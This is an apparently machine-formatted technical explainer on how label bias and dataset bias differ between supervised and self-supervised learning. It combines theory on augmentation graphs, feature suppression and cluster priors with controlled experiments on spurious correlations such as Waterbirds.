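# Dataset bias in self-supervised learning and label bias in supervised learning: how they differ and how to measure them

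## What removing labels changes, and what it leaves in place

Supervised learning trains a model on inputs, such as photographs, paired with labels that come from a person or a record, such as "doctor". The training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those labels. Self-supervised learning (SSL) uses only the inputs. The algorithm hides or alters part of each input and trains the model to predict the missing part or a second altered version, so the target comes from the data itself. This exercise is called a *pretext task*. Large language models learn this way from unlabelled text. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) lists medicine among the fields where SSL is especially useful, because labels there are costly and the eventual task may be unknown in advance.

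Training without labels removes annotators' mistakes and prejudices, but the data can still be biased. In *A study on the distribution of social biases*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) reject the common assumption that a model trained without annotators is free of bias. They argue that SSL needs so much data that often nobody can vet it, and that the data may hold social biases with or without labels. Balestriero and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite evidence that SSL models are fairer than supervised ones, though they also list fairness among the field's open questions. Separating the biases in labels from the biases in inputs resolves part of this disagreement.

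### How a model learns without labels

The simplest pretext tasks use text. In next-word prediction, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next word. In masked prediction, it fills in a word the algorithm blanked out.

The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) sorts current methods for images into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked. *Contrastive learning* makes random changes to pictures, called *augmentations*, such as cropping, shifting the colour or blurring. It trains the model to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Without the second requirement, the model could solve the task by giving every picture the same output. Non-contrastive methods such as BYOL drop that requirement and prevent this collapse by other means, for instance by training one network to predict the output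 of a second, slowly changing copy. Clustering methods alternate between grouping pictures by the similarity of their outputs and training the model to predict each picture's group number as though it were a label. A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones.

After training on any pretext task, researchers usually keep the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its *representation* or *embedding*. To find out what an embedding contains, they often use a *linear probe*. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes training a linear classifier on the representation with labelled examples, then measuring its accuracy on a validation set. The encoder stays frozen. Probing reintroduces labels, so a probe can inherit their errors like any other supervised model.

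Models that learn from captions need separate treatment because people write the captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Given a batch of N images and N texts, the model learns to predict which of the N × N possible pairings actually occurred. This is contrastive learning with a caption in place of the second crop. Nobody hired annotators, but a person who captions a photograph of a female doctor "nurse" makes the same mistake as a careless annotator. Radford and colleagues call their approach "natural language supervision" and note that earlier groups had described similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, class CLIP as weakly supervised and keep "self-supervised"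 for training on images alone. This usage is safer because a bias in CLIP may come from its captions.

### Label bias and dataset bias

*Label bias* is either systematic error in the recorded labels or the use of a label that poorly represents what one wants to predict. Annotator error is the familiar form. A poorly chosen label is harder to notice because every entry can be correct.

In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health systems treated that prediction as a measure of illness. Because Black patients have less access to care, less is spent on them than on equally ill white patients, so at any given risk score the Black patients were considerably sicker. Remedying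 the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. A later study of the case, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, notes that the classifiers predicted cost equally well for both groups, so checking accuracy against the recorded label would have revealed nothing wrong. Using a label closer to health need, such as a patient's active chronic conditions, helps.

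*Dataset bias* is a skew in which inputs are present and which features occur together, whatever their labels. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) traced it to several sources in image datasets. Collectors favour certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes (selection bias). Photographers tend to shoot the same object in similar ways (capture bias). The negative examples may represent the rest of the world poorly (negative set bias). They also list category bias, where labellers disagree about whether something is "grass" or "lawn", but that is label bias in the sense above. When they trained car classifiers on one dataset, the average score was 53.4% on test images from that dataset and 27.5% on five other datasets.

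Some of these skews exist in the world before anyone collects a picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often over water in the world, so the paper calls the link between bird and background world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird is sampling-induced, because it arose during collection. Background and signature are both *spurious features*, because they accompany the thing of interest without being what the task is about. A classifier that relies on the background can score well on average and fail on landbirds over water, so researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst. Better sampling would remove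 the link between signature and bird but not the one between background and bird, because a perfectly representative sample would still show most waterbirds over water.

### The difference in symbols

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label. The distribution behind a labelled dataset factors into two parts,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X),$$

where $P(X)$ describes which inputs occur and $P(Y \mid X)$ which labels people attach to them. Supervised training looks for a model $h$ that minimises

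$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(Y \mid x)}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big],$$

with $\ell$ a measure of error. Leaving aside whatever term prevents collapse, an SSL method that matches two views looks for an encoder $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X)}\;\mathbb{E}_{v, v' \sim A(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(f(v), f(v'))\big],$$

where $A$ is the rule that produces the altered versions $v$ and $v'$ of $x$. In masked prediction $A$ decides instead which part of $x$ to hide, and the loss compares the model's guess with the hidden part.

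The SSL objective does not use the labels $Y$. Shuffling every label in the dataset would not change SSL training, but it would make a supervised model learn meaningless associations. Label bias distorts $P(Y \mid X)$, so it cannot enter SSL pretraining, while dataset bias distorts $P(X)$ and enters both kinds of training.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove a sharper version of this for an idealised two-view objective with unlimited data. They define an operator $T$ that takes a function of one view and returns its expected value on another view of the same instance:

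$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\big].$$

A function that $T$ hardly shrinks is stable across views. At the optimum, an encoder with $r$ dimensions keeps exactly the $r$ most stable functions, regardless of the labels. The task matters only afterwards, in determining how much of it the kept functions can express. Luthra and colleagues give the example of an encoder trained on face pictures with altered colours, which might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose information about hair colour. This loss is *objective-induced bias*, a tilt towards some features that comes from the pretext task, the augmentations or the architecture and would exist even with perfectly balanced data. Moving from supervised learning to SSL removes the dependence on $P(Y \mid X)$ and adds a dependence on $A$, which engineers choose.

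$P(X)$ also affects the two settings differently. A supervised model with unlimited data and capacity would learn the right $P(Y \mid x)$ for every input that occurs, however rare. In practice, data and capacity are limited, which reduces accuracy most on rare inputs. An SSL encoder with a fixed number of dimensions would still depend on $P(X)$ even with unlimited data, because $P(X)$ and $A$ together determine which functions are the most stable. Collecting more data from a skewed source therefore makes the estimate of these functions more precise but doesn't remove the skew.

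Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model how annotators might distort $P(Y \mid X)$. Inputs come from $P(X)$ as they should, and only the labelling goes wrong. The annotators intend to be accurate, so the biased label function $y_{\text{bias}}$ is the one closest to the true function $y_{\text{true}}$ among all those with a given amount of bias. (Closeness here means KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.) It follows that

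$$y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big\{-\sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k(x,y)\Big\}.$$

Each $c_k$ encodes a fairness condition, such as equal rates of positive labels across groups, and $\lambda_k$ sets how far the labels depart from it. For example, a fair annotator might label a photograph of a woman in scrubs "doctor" rather than "nurse" with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the exponential factor multiplies those odds by 0.26, they fall to about 2.3 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.7.

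Because the distortion has this form, Jiang and Nachum can undo it without changing any labels. They weight each training example and prove that training on the weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different distribution of inputs. In their model, bias multiplies a label's true probability, so it can never produce a label whose true probability is zero. The model therefore fits biased judgments in ambiguous cases better than clear errors.

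### A thousand photographs of doctors

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs of doctors, 800 of men and 200 of women, and annotators label 60 of the women "nurse". The labels are wrong for 6% of the photographs overall, but for 30% of those of women and none of those of men. A supervised classifier trained on these labels will tend to predict "nurse" too often for women. Correcting the 60 labels removes the label bias completely.

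After relabelling, the set still contains four photographs of men for every one of a woman. Balancing it requires adding 600 photographs of women, dropping 600 of men, or counting each photograph of a woman four times. Otherwise, the supervised model and the SSL encoder both train on the 80/20 mix. Changing the labels has no effect on the SSL encoder, because the pictures stay the same.

Whether an 80/20 split between male and female doctors is a distortion depends on the actual share of women among doctors. If half the doctors in the country are women, sampling caused the skew. If a fifth are, the dataset is accurate, and the objection is to the real imbalance or to letting a model associate a profession with a gender. Torralba and Efros point out that measuring any dataset's bias would require comparing it with the real visual world, which would itself have to be represented as a dataset.

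Label bias becomes dataset bias when collectors use biased labels to filter the data. Suppose the collectors in the example want only doctors and throw out the 60 pictures that the annotators called "nurse". The set now has 940 photographs, of which 140, or 14.9%, show women. The SSL encoder receives no labels, but the annotators' error has now changed $P(X)$, and correcting labels no longer helps because the pictures are gone.

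### Human selection in unlabelled data

The procedure used to build ImageNet, long the standard training set in SSL research on images, allowed this kind of error. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how its creators took categories from WordNet, a database of English nouns grouped by meaning, and queried several image search engines for each one. Only about a tenth of such search results were accurate, so the creators paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to click on the pictures that contained the thing searched for. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), a picture's label is the category behind the search query, and only pictures with a "convincing majority" of votes were included. For the challenge based on ImageNet, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that at least ten people voted on each picture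 in an initial sample for every category.

Researchers who train an SSL model on "unlabelled" ImageNet remove the labels but still use images that people selected. Each image was included because several people agreed that it shows a nameable thing. Balestriero and colleagues observe that the categories are roughly equal in size and that the object tends to sit prominently in the middle of the frame. Footage from a continuously running camera would be unlikely to have these properties. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that most images in ImageNet's challenge subset come from Europe and the United States.

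Larger and newer training sets are still linked to labelled data. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built the training set for DINOv2, an influential SSL model from Meta, starting from 1.2 billion web images. They embedded each image with an SSL encoder trained on ImageNet, then retrieved the images closest to those in a list of existing datasets, most of them labelled benchmarks. No annotator took part in the retrieval, but according to the composition they published, about 112 million of the final 142 million images (79%) either belong to ImageNet or were included because they resembled an ImageNet image.

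Its successor drew on a much larger pool of about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts that had already passed the platform's moderation. Siméoni and colleagues grouped these by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.689 billion images. They then added images retrieved for their similarity to chosen datasets, along with several public datasets unchanged. Batches containing only ImageNet images made up 10% of training. Curation improved the result in a shorter trial, where a model trained on the raw pool scored 70.1% on a species-recognition test and one trained on the full mixture scored 87.0%. However, the tests they used to judge the mixture also rely on human labels.

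In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) identify search engines and the choice of 1,000 labels as ImageNet's main sources of bias. They built a set of 1.4 million pictures using neither, starting from 100 million images on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but human choices still shaped it. They kept only images with a permissive licence, used automatic detectors to remove pictures of people, and capped each photographer at 80 images because a small number had supplied a large share. Paid annotators then spent three weeks looking for remaining people, personal information and offensive content, and flagged about 2% of the images. The roughly 552,000 pictures with location data cluster in the United States, Europe and Japan, probably because Flickr's users do. Asano and colleagues warn against treating the set as free of bias. Dropping the search terms removed one layer of selection,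 but the contents still depend on who takes photographs and uploads them.

Labels have also shaped the pretext task. Balestriero and colleagues report that researchers designed the usual combination of crops and colour changes to do well on ImageNet classification, and that altering colours helps with many classification tasks but not with every other use. ImageNet's labels helped engineers decide which loss to keep, even though the labels never enter the loss of an encoder trained this way.

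After pretraining, most applications need labels again. A distortion in the embedding can already be a *representation harm*, as when an encoder merges one group with another. *Allocation harm*, meaning worse decisions or more errors for a group, arises when the model is used for a task, and somebody has usually chosen the target for that task. If a hospital trained an encoder on unlabelled patient records and then fitted it to predict the cost of care, it would have the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, even if the pretraining had introduced no bias.

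## Theory: how a model trained without labels can come to prefer the wrong feature

A supervised network learns features that help it predict the labels. If the labels are bird species, it lowers its loss by encoding whatever separates the species in the training images, whether beaks or backgrounds. An SSL encoder has no labels and, in the idealised setting of Luthra and colleagues, keeps the features that are most stable across altered versions of an image. Several groups have worked out when these stable features are the wrong ones. Skewed data causes some of these failures, but the clearest one occurs without any skew.

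### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, turned the question into one about a graph. Each node is an altered image, meaning one possible crop or recolouring of some photograph. Two nodes share an edge if both can arise from the same photograph, and the weight of the edge is the probability of drawing that pair:

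$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[A(x \mid \bar x)\,A(x' \mid \bar x)\big].$$

Here $\bar x$ is a photograph from the population and $A$ is the augmentation rule. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never have a common source, so the weight between them is close to zero. Crops of two very different French bulldogs have no common source either, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. The graph covers every image that could occur. If it covered only a finite training set, it would have almost no edges between photographs, because two photographs would hardly ever produce the same crop.

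HaoChen and colleagues train an encoder $f$ with $k$ output dimensions on what they call the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two versions of one photograph, and $x^-$ is a version of a photograph drawn independently. The first term rewards similar embeddings for versions of the same photograph. The second pushes the embeddings of random pairs towards right angles to each other.

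To find the minimum, let $w_x$ be the total weight of the edges at $x$, and let $M$ be the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. Writing $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\sum_{x,x'}\big(M_{xx'} - u_x^\top u_{x'}\big)^2 = \mathcal{L}(f) + \text{constant},$$

because $w_{xx'}$ is the chance of drawing $x$ and $x'$ from one photograph and $w_x w_{x'}$ the chance of drawing them independently. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to approximating $M$ as well as $k$ dimensions allow. By a classical theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation uses the $k$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue (and possibly rotated together). An eigenvector assigns a number to every image, and its eigenvalue is large if images joined by heavy edges receive similar numbers. Up to a rescaling, $M$ is the operator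 $T$ of the previous section written as a matrix.

From this, HaoChen and colleagues prove that the error of the best linear probe is at most about $\epsilon/\rho^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate at which some classifier can predict the class from an augmented image, and $\rho$ measures how many edges must be cut to split the graph into about $k/2$ pieces. The bound requires at least twice as many dimensions as classes and a network able to represent the optimal encoder. It is most useful when augmentations rarely blur the border between classes. But the proof uses the class only through the graph's edges, so if the augmentations hardly ever change the background, the same theorem guarantees an accurate probe for backgrounds. An encoder with few dimensions may be able to represent only one of the two features.

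### Four groups of equal size

The waterbirds and landbirds from the previous section illustrate this choice. Their images form four groups, because each kind of bird can appear over water or land. Suppose the groups are equally large, so the background gives no information about the species, and all images in a group have the same edges, so one node can represent the group. Each entry of $M$ is then the chance that a second version of a photograph falls into a particular group, given the first version's group.

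Let $r$ be the weight within a group, $s$ the weight between groups that share the spurious attribute (the background), $c$ the weight between groups that share the class (the species), and $o$ the weight between groups that share neither. The four add up to 1. A crop adds to $s$ when, for example, it cuts off the beak and feet and leaves a dark shape over water that could be either kind of bird. Cropping can hide the species more easily than it can make water look like land, so $s$ may well exceed $c$.

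With the groups in the order waterbird over water, waterbird over land, landbird over water, landbird over land, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} r & c & s & o\\ c & r & o & s\\ s & o & r & c\\ o & s & c & r \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,-1,1,-1)$ is positive over water and negative over land. Multiplying it by $M$ gives $r-c+s-o$ in the first entry and the same number with alternating signs in the others, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $r+s-c-o$. The other three eigenvectors can be checked the same way. The last column uses $r=0.60$, $s=0.25$, $c=0.10$ and $o=0.05$.

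| Direction | Vector | Eigenvalue | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $r+s+c+o$ | 1.00 |
| Background | $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | $r+s-c-o$ | 0.70 |
| Species | $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | $r+c-s-o$ | 0.40 |
| Combination of both | $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | $r+o-s-c$ | 0.30 |

The constant direction always comes first and does not distinguish between any of the images. An encoder with room for one more direction keeps the background, so it gives both kinds of bird over water the same embedding. No probe can then identify the species better than chance, however many correct labels it gets. More photographs would not help, nor would rebalancing, since the groups are already balanced. The background and species eigenvalues differ by $2(s-c)$, so their order depends only on which of $s$ and $c$ is larger. An augmentation that often replaced the background would raise $c$ and could reverse the order.

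Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues make this argument in *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024). Using a proxy, they estimated $s$ to be larger than $c$ on all four image datasets they measured. They also conclude that a classifier trained on the embeddings will rely on the spurious attribute even when the encoder has room for both features. Whether it does depends on the labels used to train the classifier. With a third dimension, each group has a background coordinate of about ±0.84 (±√0.70) and a species coordinate of about ±0.63 (±√0.40). HaoChen and colleagues prove that such rescaling does not change how well the best linear probe can perform. If the labelled examples cover all four groups, a probe can read the species off its own coordinate without error.

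Suppose instead that the labelled examples contain only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Both coordinates separate the classes, and a classifier that maximises the margin between them weights each coordinate by its scale. For a waterbird over land, the species then contributes 0.40 to the score and the background −0.70. The total is −0.30, so the classifier predicts "landbird". The smaller scale of the species coordinate matters only when the labels can be fitted using either coordinate.

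Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions instead of one, but real pictures also vary in far more than two ways, so features still compete for limited space. The assumption that all images in a group have the same edges is less realistic. Cropping probably hides the species less often when the bird fills the frame than when it is far away, so the encoder might keep the species for some pictures and lose it for others.

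### The same pictures with labels

In supervised contrastive learning, two pictures form a pair if they have the same label. With correct species labels and four equal groups, a waterbird over water is as likely to be paired with a waterbird over land as with one over water. That gives $r=c=0.5$ and $s=o=0$. The species direction now has eigenvalue 1 and the background direction 0, so the optimal encoder drops the background.

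In this example, the background predicts the species no better than chance, so a supervised classifier gains nothing from using it. The background would help the classifier only if it correlated with the label, but the SSL encoder above came to prefer the background without any such correlation.

Selecting features by label can also make a model lose differences within a class. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses training with and without labels in one linear model. Each input is the sum of a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature such as grass or forest, and noise. Some of the solutions that minimise the supervised contrastive loss preserve the subclass, but the one with the smallest weights loses it, so no linear classifier on its embeddings can tell fluffy animals from the rest better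 than chance. In the paper's experiments, models trained by gradient descent learned the subclass early in training and later unlearned it.

A label-trained encoder may therefore merge subgroups within a class, while an SSL encoder still separates them. Xue and colleagues assume balanced data, orthogonal features and very high-dimensional inputs, so their theorems do not apply to skewed datasets.

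### A small group next to a large one

*An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2023) studies group size, which the four-group example held fixed. It uses a *stochastic block model*, a random graph whose nodes belong to groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the nodes, and a node in group $k$ links to a node in group $l$ with probability $\alpha_{kl}$. Each node is an image, and a link means that two images are versions of the same picture or of similar pictures.

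They assume that the encoder can place any input anywhere on a sphere, which removes the influence of the network's architecture. They also assume that every group has some links and that the average embedding of each group settles down as the graph grows. The theorem is that all members of group $k$ then end up at a single point $h_k$. These points minimise

$$-\sum_k \pi_k\,\frac{\sum_l \pi_l\alpha_{kl}\,h_k^\top h_l/\tau}{\sum_l \pi_l\alpha_{kl}} \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \log \sum_l \pi_l\, e^{h_k^\top h_l/\tau}.$$

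The constant $\tau$, called the *temperature*, sets how much the loss concentrates on very similar pairs. The first term pulls linked groups together, and the second pushes groups apart, with large groups exerting the strongest push.

The fraction in the first term suggests why small groups are at risk. Suppose members of a minority link to each other with probability 0.8 and to members of a related majority with probability 0.2. If the two groups are the same size, 20% of the pull on the minority is towards the majority. If the minority is a sixteenth the size of the majority, its internal links count for only $0.8/16 = 0.05$, and the majority's share of the pull rises to $0.2/0.25$, or 80%.

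Maity and colleagues simulated three groups, of which only the first two were linked to each other. They shrank the first group from 64 members to 16 and then to 4. Its cosine similarity to the second group rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and then 0.83, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. The similarity between the second and third groups fell from −0.87 to −1. The two large groups therefore ended up pointing in opposite directions, and the small group moved closer to the one it was linked to.

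The theorem covers only the collapse within each group. The evidence that two groups can merge comes from the simulation and from solving the minimisation numerically. In the numerical solutions, the first two groups became identical when the small one made up less than about 1/64 of the data and the link probability between them was 0.4. At a link probability of 0.1, they stayed apart even at that size. In this model, then, a rare group is erased only if the augmentations, or the pictures themselves, also make it similar to a larger group. Maity and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after removing most images of one class.

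Supervised networks also map the members of a class to nearly one point, but annotators define those classes. If two classes merged, the network would misclassify examples and its loss would rise, though not by much if one class was rare. The SSL loss does not directly penalize confusing two groups. It rises only if the encoder fails to match versions of the same image or to spread the embeddings out.

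### Feature suppression

An encoder can also ignore a feature that is common, visible and stable, because an easier one is enough to keep the loss low. Researchers call this *feature suppression*. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) placed two handwritten digits on a canvas. They kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other from that size to 80 × 80. They trained one network with labels and another with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, then tested linear probes on single digits.

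Accuracy on the small digit fell from 99.1% to 99.0% with labels, but from 98.7% to 20.3% with SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit stayed around 99%. At a lower temperature, accuracy on the small digit fell less, to 39.9%.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that better optimisation would not solve the problem. They define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. Their proof assumes that there are several independent features, each spread uniformly over a sphere, and that each image is compared with an unlimited number of others. Under these assumptions, for any feature, the standard contrastive loss can be minimised by an encoder that suppresses the feature or by one that distinguishes all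 its values.

The loss is lowest when all versions of an image have the same embedding and the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs one uniformly distributed feature and discards everything else meets both conditions. The proposition shows that the loss permits suppression, but it can't be used to predict how often suppression happens, because real features are neither independent nor uniform.

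In practice, a lower loss can accompany a worse representation. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature, or comparing each image with images more similar to it, made encoders better at recognising shape and texture and worse at recognising colour.

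A second proposition helps explain the trade-off. If all the images in a comparison share a feature, that feature cannot help tell them apart, and every optimal encoder suppresses it. Harder comparisons come closer to this situation because their images are nearly alike in the features the encoder already uses. Supervised networks are also prone to shortcuts, but in SSL engineers can change which features are selected by adjusting the difficulty of the comparisons, without changing any labels, though they still have to know which features they want.

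Chen and colleagues also added a random number to each image as extra channels, which the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to ruin the encoder's representation of the picture. The encoder only has to distinguish each image from the others in its batch, the set of images it processes together. Ten bits provide 1,024 different codes, so the random number is nearly enough for a batch of about that size. With each further bit, the batch would have to roughly double before the encoder needed the picture again. The non-contrastive method BYOL also showed feature suppression in a preliminary test.

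When several solutions minimize the loss, which one the model learns depends on something else. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, it depends on gradient descent's tendency towards simple solutions. They prove that the SSL solution with the smallest weights suppresses features when the embedding has too few dimensions, or when the augmentations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. Adding dimensions does not fix the second case. In this model, training on a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses prevents feature suppression and keeps subclasses distinct, but it requires labels.

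Correlated features make suppression easier. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider medical data in which most sick patients are old and most healthy ones young. They argue that if age is easier to see than disease, an encoder can minimise the loss on these patients by representing age alone. Young sick patients and old healthy ones could correct this, but they are too few to affect the average loss much. Zhu and colleagues do not prove a theorem, but they observe that SimCLR is slower to match versions of an image when the example breaks a correlation. Supervised networks also learn such examples more slowly.

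*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) lists other proposed causes of suppression. Augmentations may destroy the feature, as recolouring destroys hair colour. The loss may also contain a hidden assumption about how the data divide into clusters.

### A preference for clusters of equal size

*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) examines that assumption. Many SSL methods force embeddings to spread out so that they don't all become identical. The paper shows that several of these methods are variants of K-means, an algorithm that divides data into a fixed number of clusters and works best when the clusters are about the same size.

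The link is clearest in SwAV, a clustering method that requires every cluster to receive the same share of the images. MSN, which matches a partly masked image to another view of the same image, instead rewards high entropy in the average cluster assignment, and entropy is highest when all clusters are equally full. The proof for VICReg, which keeps the dimensions of the embedding varied and uncorrelated, uses a simplified loss that weights matching the two views far more than spreading out the embeddings. The result applies to SimCLR only under conditions that make its loss equivalent to VICReg's.

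Suppose an encoder could sort the thousand photographs of doctors from the previous section into two clusters. Separating the 800 men from the 200 women gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, whereas separating the 500 indoor pictures from the 500 outdoor ones gives 1 bit. If both features were equally stable under augmentation, an objective that rewards entropy would favour the indoor–outdoor split. The skew in the data matters because this objective penalises uneven groups. In supervised learning, the labels define the groups and the objective does not reward evenness, so a network can learn an 80/20 distinction, although it may still do worse on the smaller group.

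Assran and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet by changing the mix of classes in each batch. Normal batches drew on 960 of the 1,000 classes. Skewed batches contained 8 classes for SimCLR and only 2 for MSN and VICReg, although every image was still equally likely to appear over the course of training. Skewing the batches lowered a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. The same encoders' scores on depth tests changed by less than two points in either direction, so they seem to have lost more information about object classes than about layout.

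The losses fit the theory, since an encoder that must spread a batch of two classes over many clusters has to divide each class by some other feature. For SimCLR, however, the second proposition of Robinson and colleagues offers another explanation, which is that class is less useful for telling images apart when many images in the batch share it. The experiment's batches are also far more extreme than random sampling from a skewed dataset would normally produce.

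Engineers can adjust the preference for evenly sized clusters. Assran and colleagues replaced the even distribution in MSN with one that has a few large clusters and many small ones. This gave better representations on photographs of plants and animals with naturally uneven species counts. Engineers who do this must still guess the distribution, because they cannot count the images in each class without labels.

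### Masked prediction

The theorems above concern encoders that match different views of an input. A masked autoencoder (MAE) instead reconstructs hidden patches and does not need to push the embeddings of different images apart. When Assran and colleagues trained an MAE on the skewed batches, its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points for data2vec, which predicts a network's internal representation of the hidden parts and, like MAE, uses no batch statistics. The equal-cluster preference therefore seems specific to methods that explicitly spread out their embeddings.

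Reconstruction may also protect against suppression. The random bits that disabled contrastive learning in the experiments of Chen and colleagues had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The few bits that are enough to identify an image within a batch are not enough to rebuild its pixels. *Learning the Unlearned* describes a method that adds a reconstruction loss to contrastive training for this reason, but says it requires too much computation for models on the scale of CLIP. Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier method that combined contrastive learning with reconstruction and avoided suppressing some features in favor of others.

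Some theory exists for reconstruction, but it relies on a strong condition. HaoChen and colleagues describe work from 2020 by Lee and colleagues, who proved that predicting one part of an input from another yields good features for a later task if the two parts are independent given the label, and later relaxed this to approximate independence. Photographs of birds would violate the condition badly. Even among pictures of waterbirds, water in the left half makes water in the right half much more likely. Predicting the hidden half then rewards the encoder for representing the background, and if the loss averages over pixels, a lake gets more weight than a beak because it covers more of them.

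## Controlled experiments: training on data with a known bias

The theory predicts which features an SSL encoder will keep, given its augmentations and the mix of images in its training data. Researchers test such predictions by adding a bias to a dataset, or varying an existing one, and retraining with everything else unchanged. Because they know which group each image belongs to, they can measure the bias's effect on each group.

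### A spurious feature in the training images

Hamidieh and colleagues used five image datasets in which the class tends to occur with an irrelevant attribute. On four of them, they estimated how often augmentations make one group look like another. For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to tell the two apart, then tested it on augmented pictures. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% for groups that share a background, 11.2% for groups that share a species and 7.8% for groups that share neither. Species may be harder to tell apart than backgrounds from CLIP embeddings even in unaltered pictures, so the augmentations may not account for the whole difference.

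They then trained encoders from scratch with SimSiam, a non-contrastive method. They fitted linear probes to these encoders and to encoders trained with labels, using a balanced sample in which the attribute no longer predicted the class. The table gives the pairwise test's error rates and the probes' worst-group accuracy, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Error, same attribute | Error, same class | Worst group, SSL | Worst group, supervised |
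|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 10.4 | 3.7 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit group | Colour | 31.6 | 8.3 | 80.7 | 94.9 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 16.3 | 13.6 | 42.3 | 83.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | Object | Colour of added lines | not measured | not measured | 43.4 | 79.6 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water | 25.3 | 11.2 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

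On Waterbirds, the SSL encoder's average accuracy was 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from an encoder that had learned nothing, so the 48.3% alone is weak evidence of a preference for backgrounds. Repeating the pairwise test on the SSL encoder's own embeddings gives better evidence. The error was 44.9% for groups that differ only in species and 9.4% for groups that differ only in background, which shows that the encoder had learned to recognise backgrounds and almost nothing about the birds.

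Zhu and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation. They gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 its own type of visual noise, applied it to between 95% and 99.5% of the class's pictures, and tested on pictures where the noise was unrelated to the class. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 44.1% at a correlation of 95% to 23.0% at 99.5%. They fitted the probe on the same skewed pictures, so the drop reflects both information the encoder lost and errors the probe learned from the skewed data.

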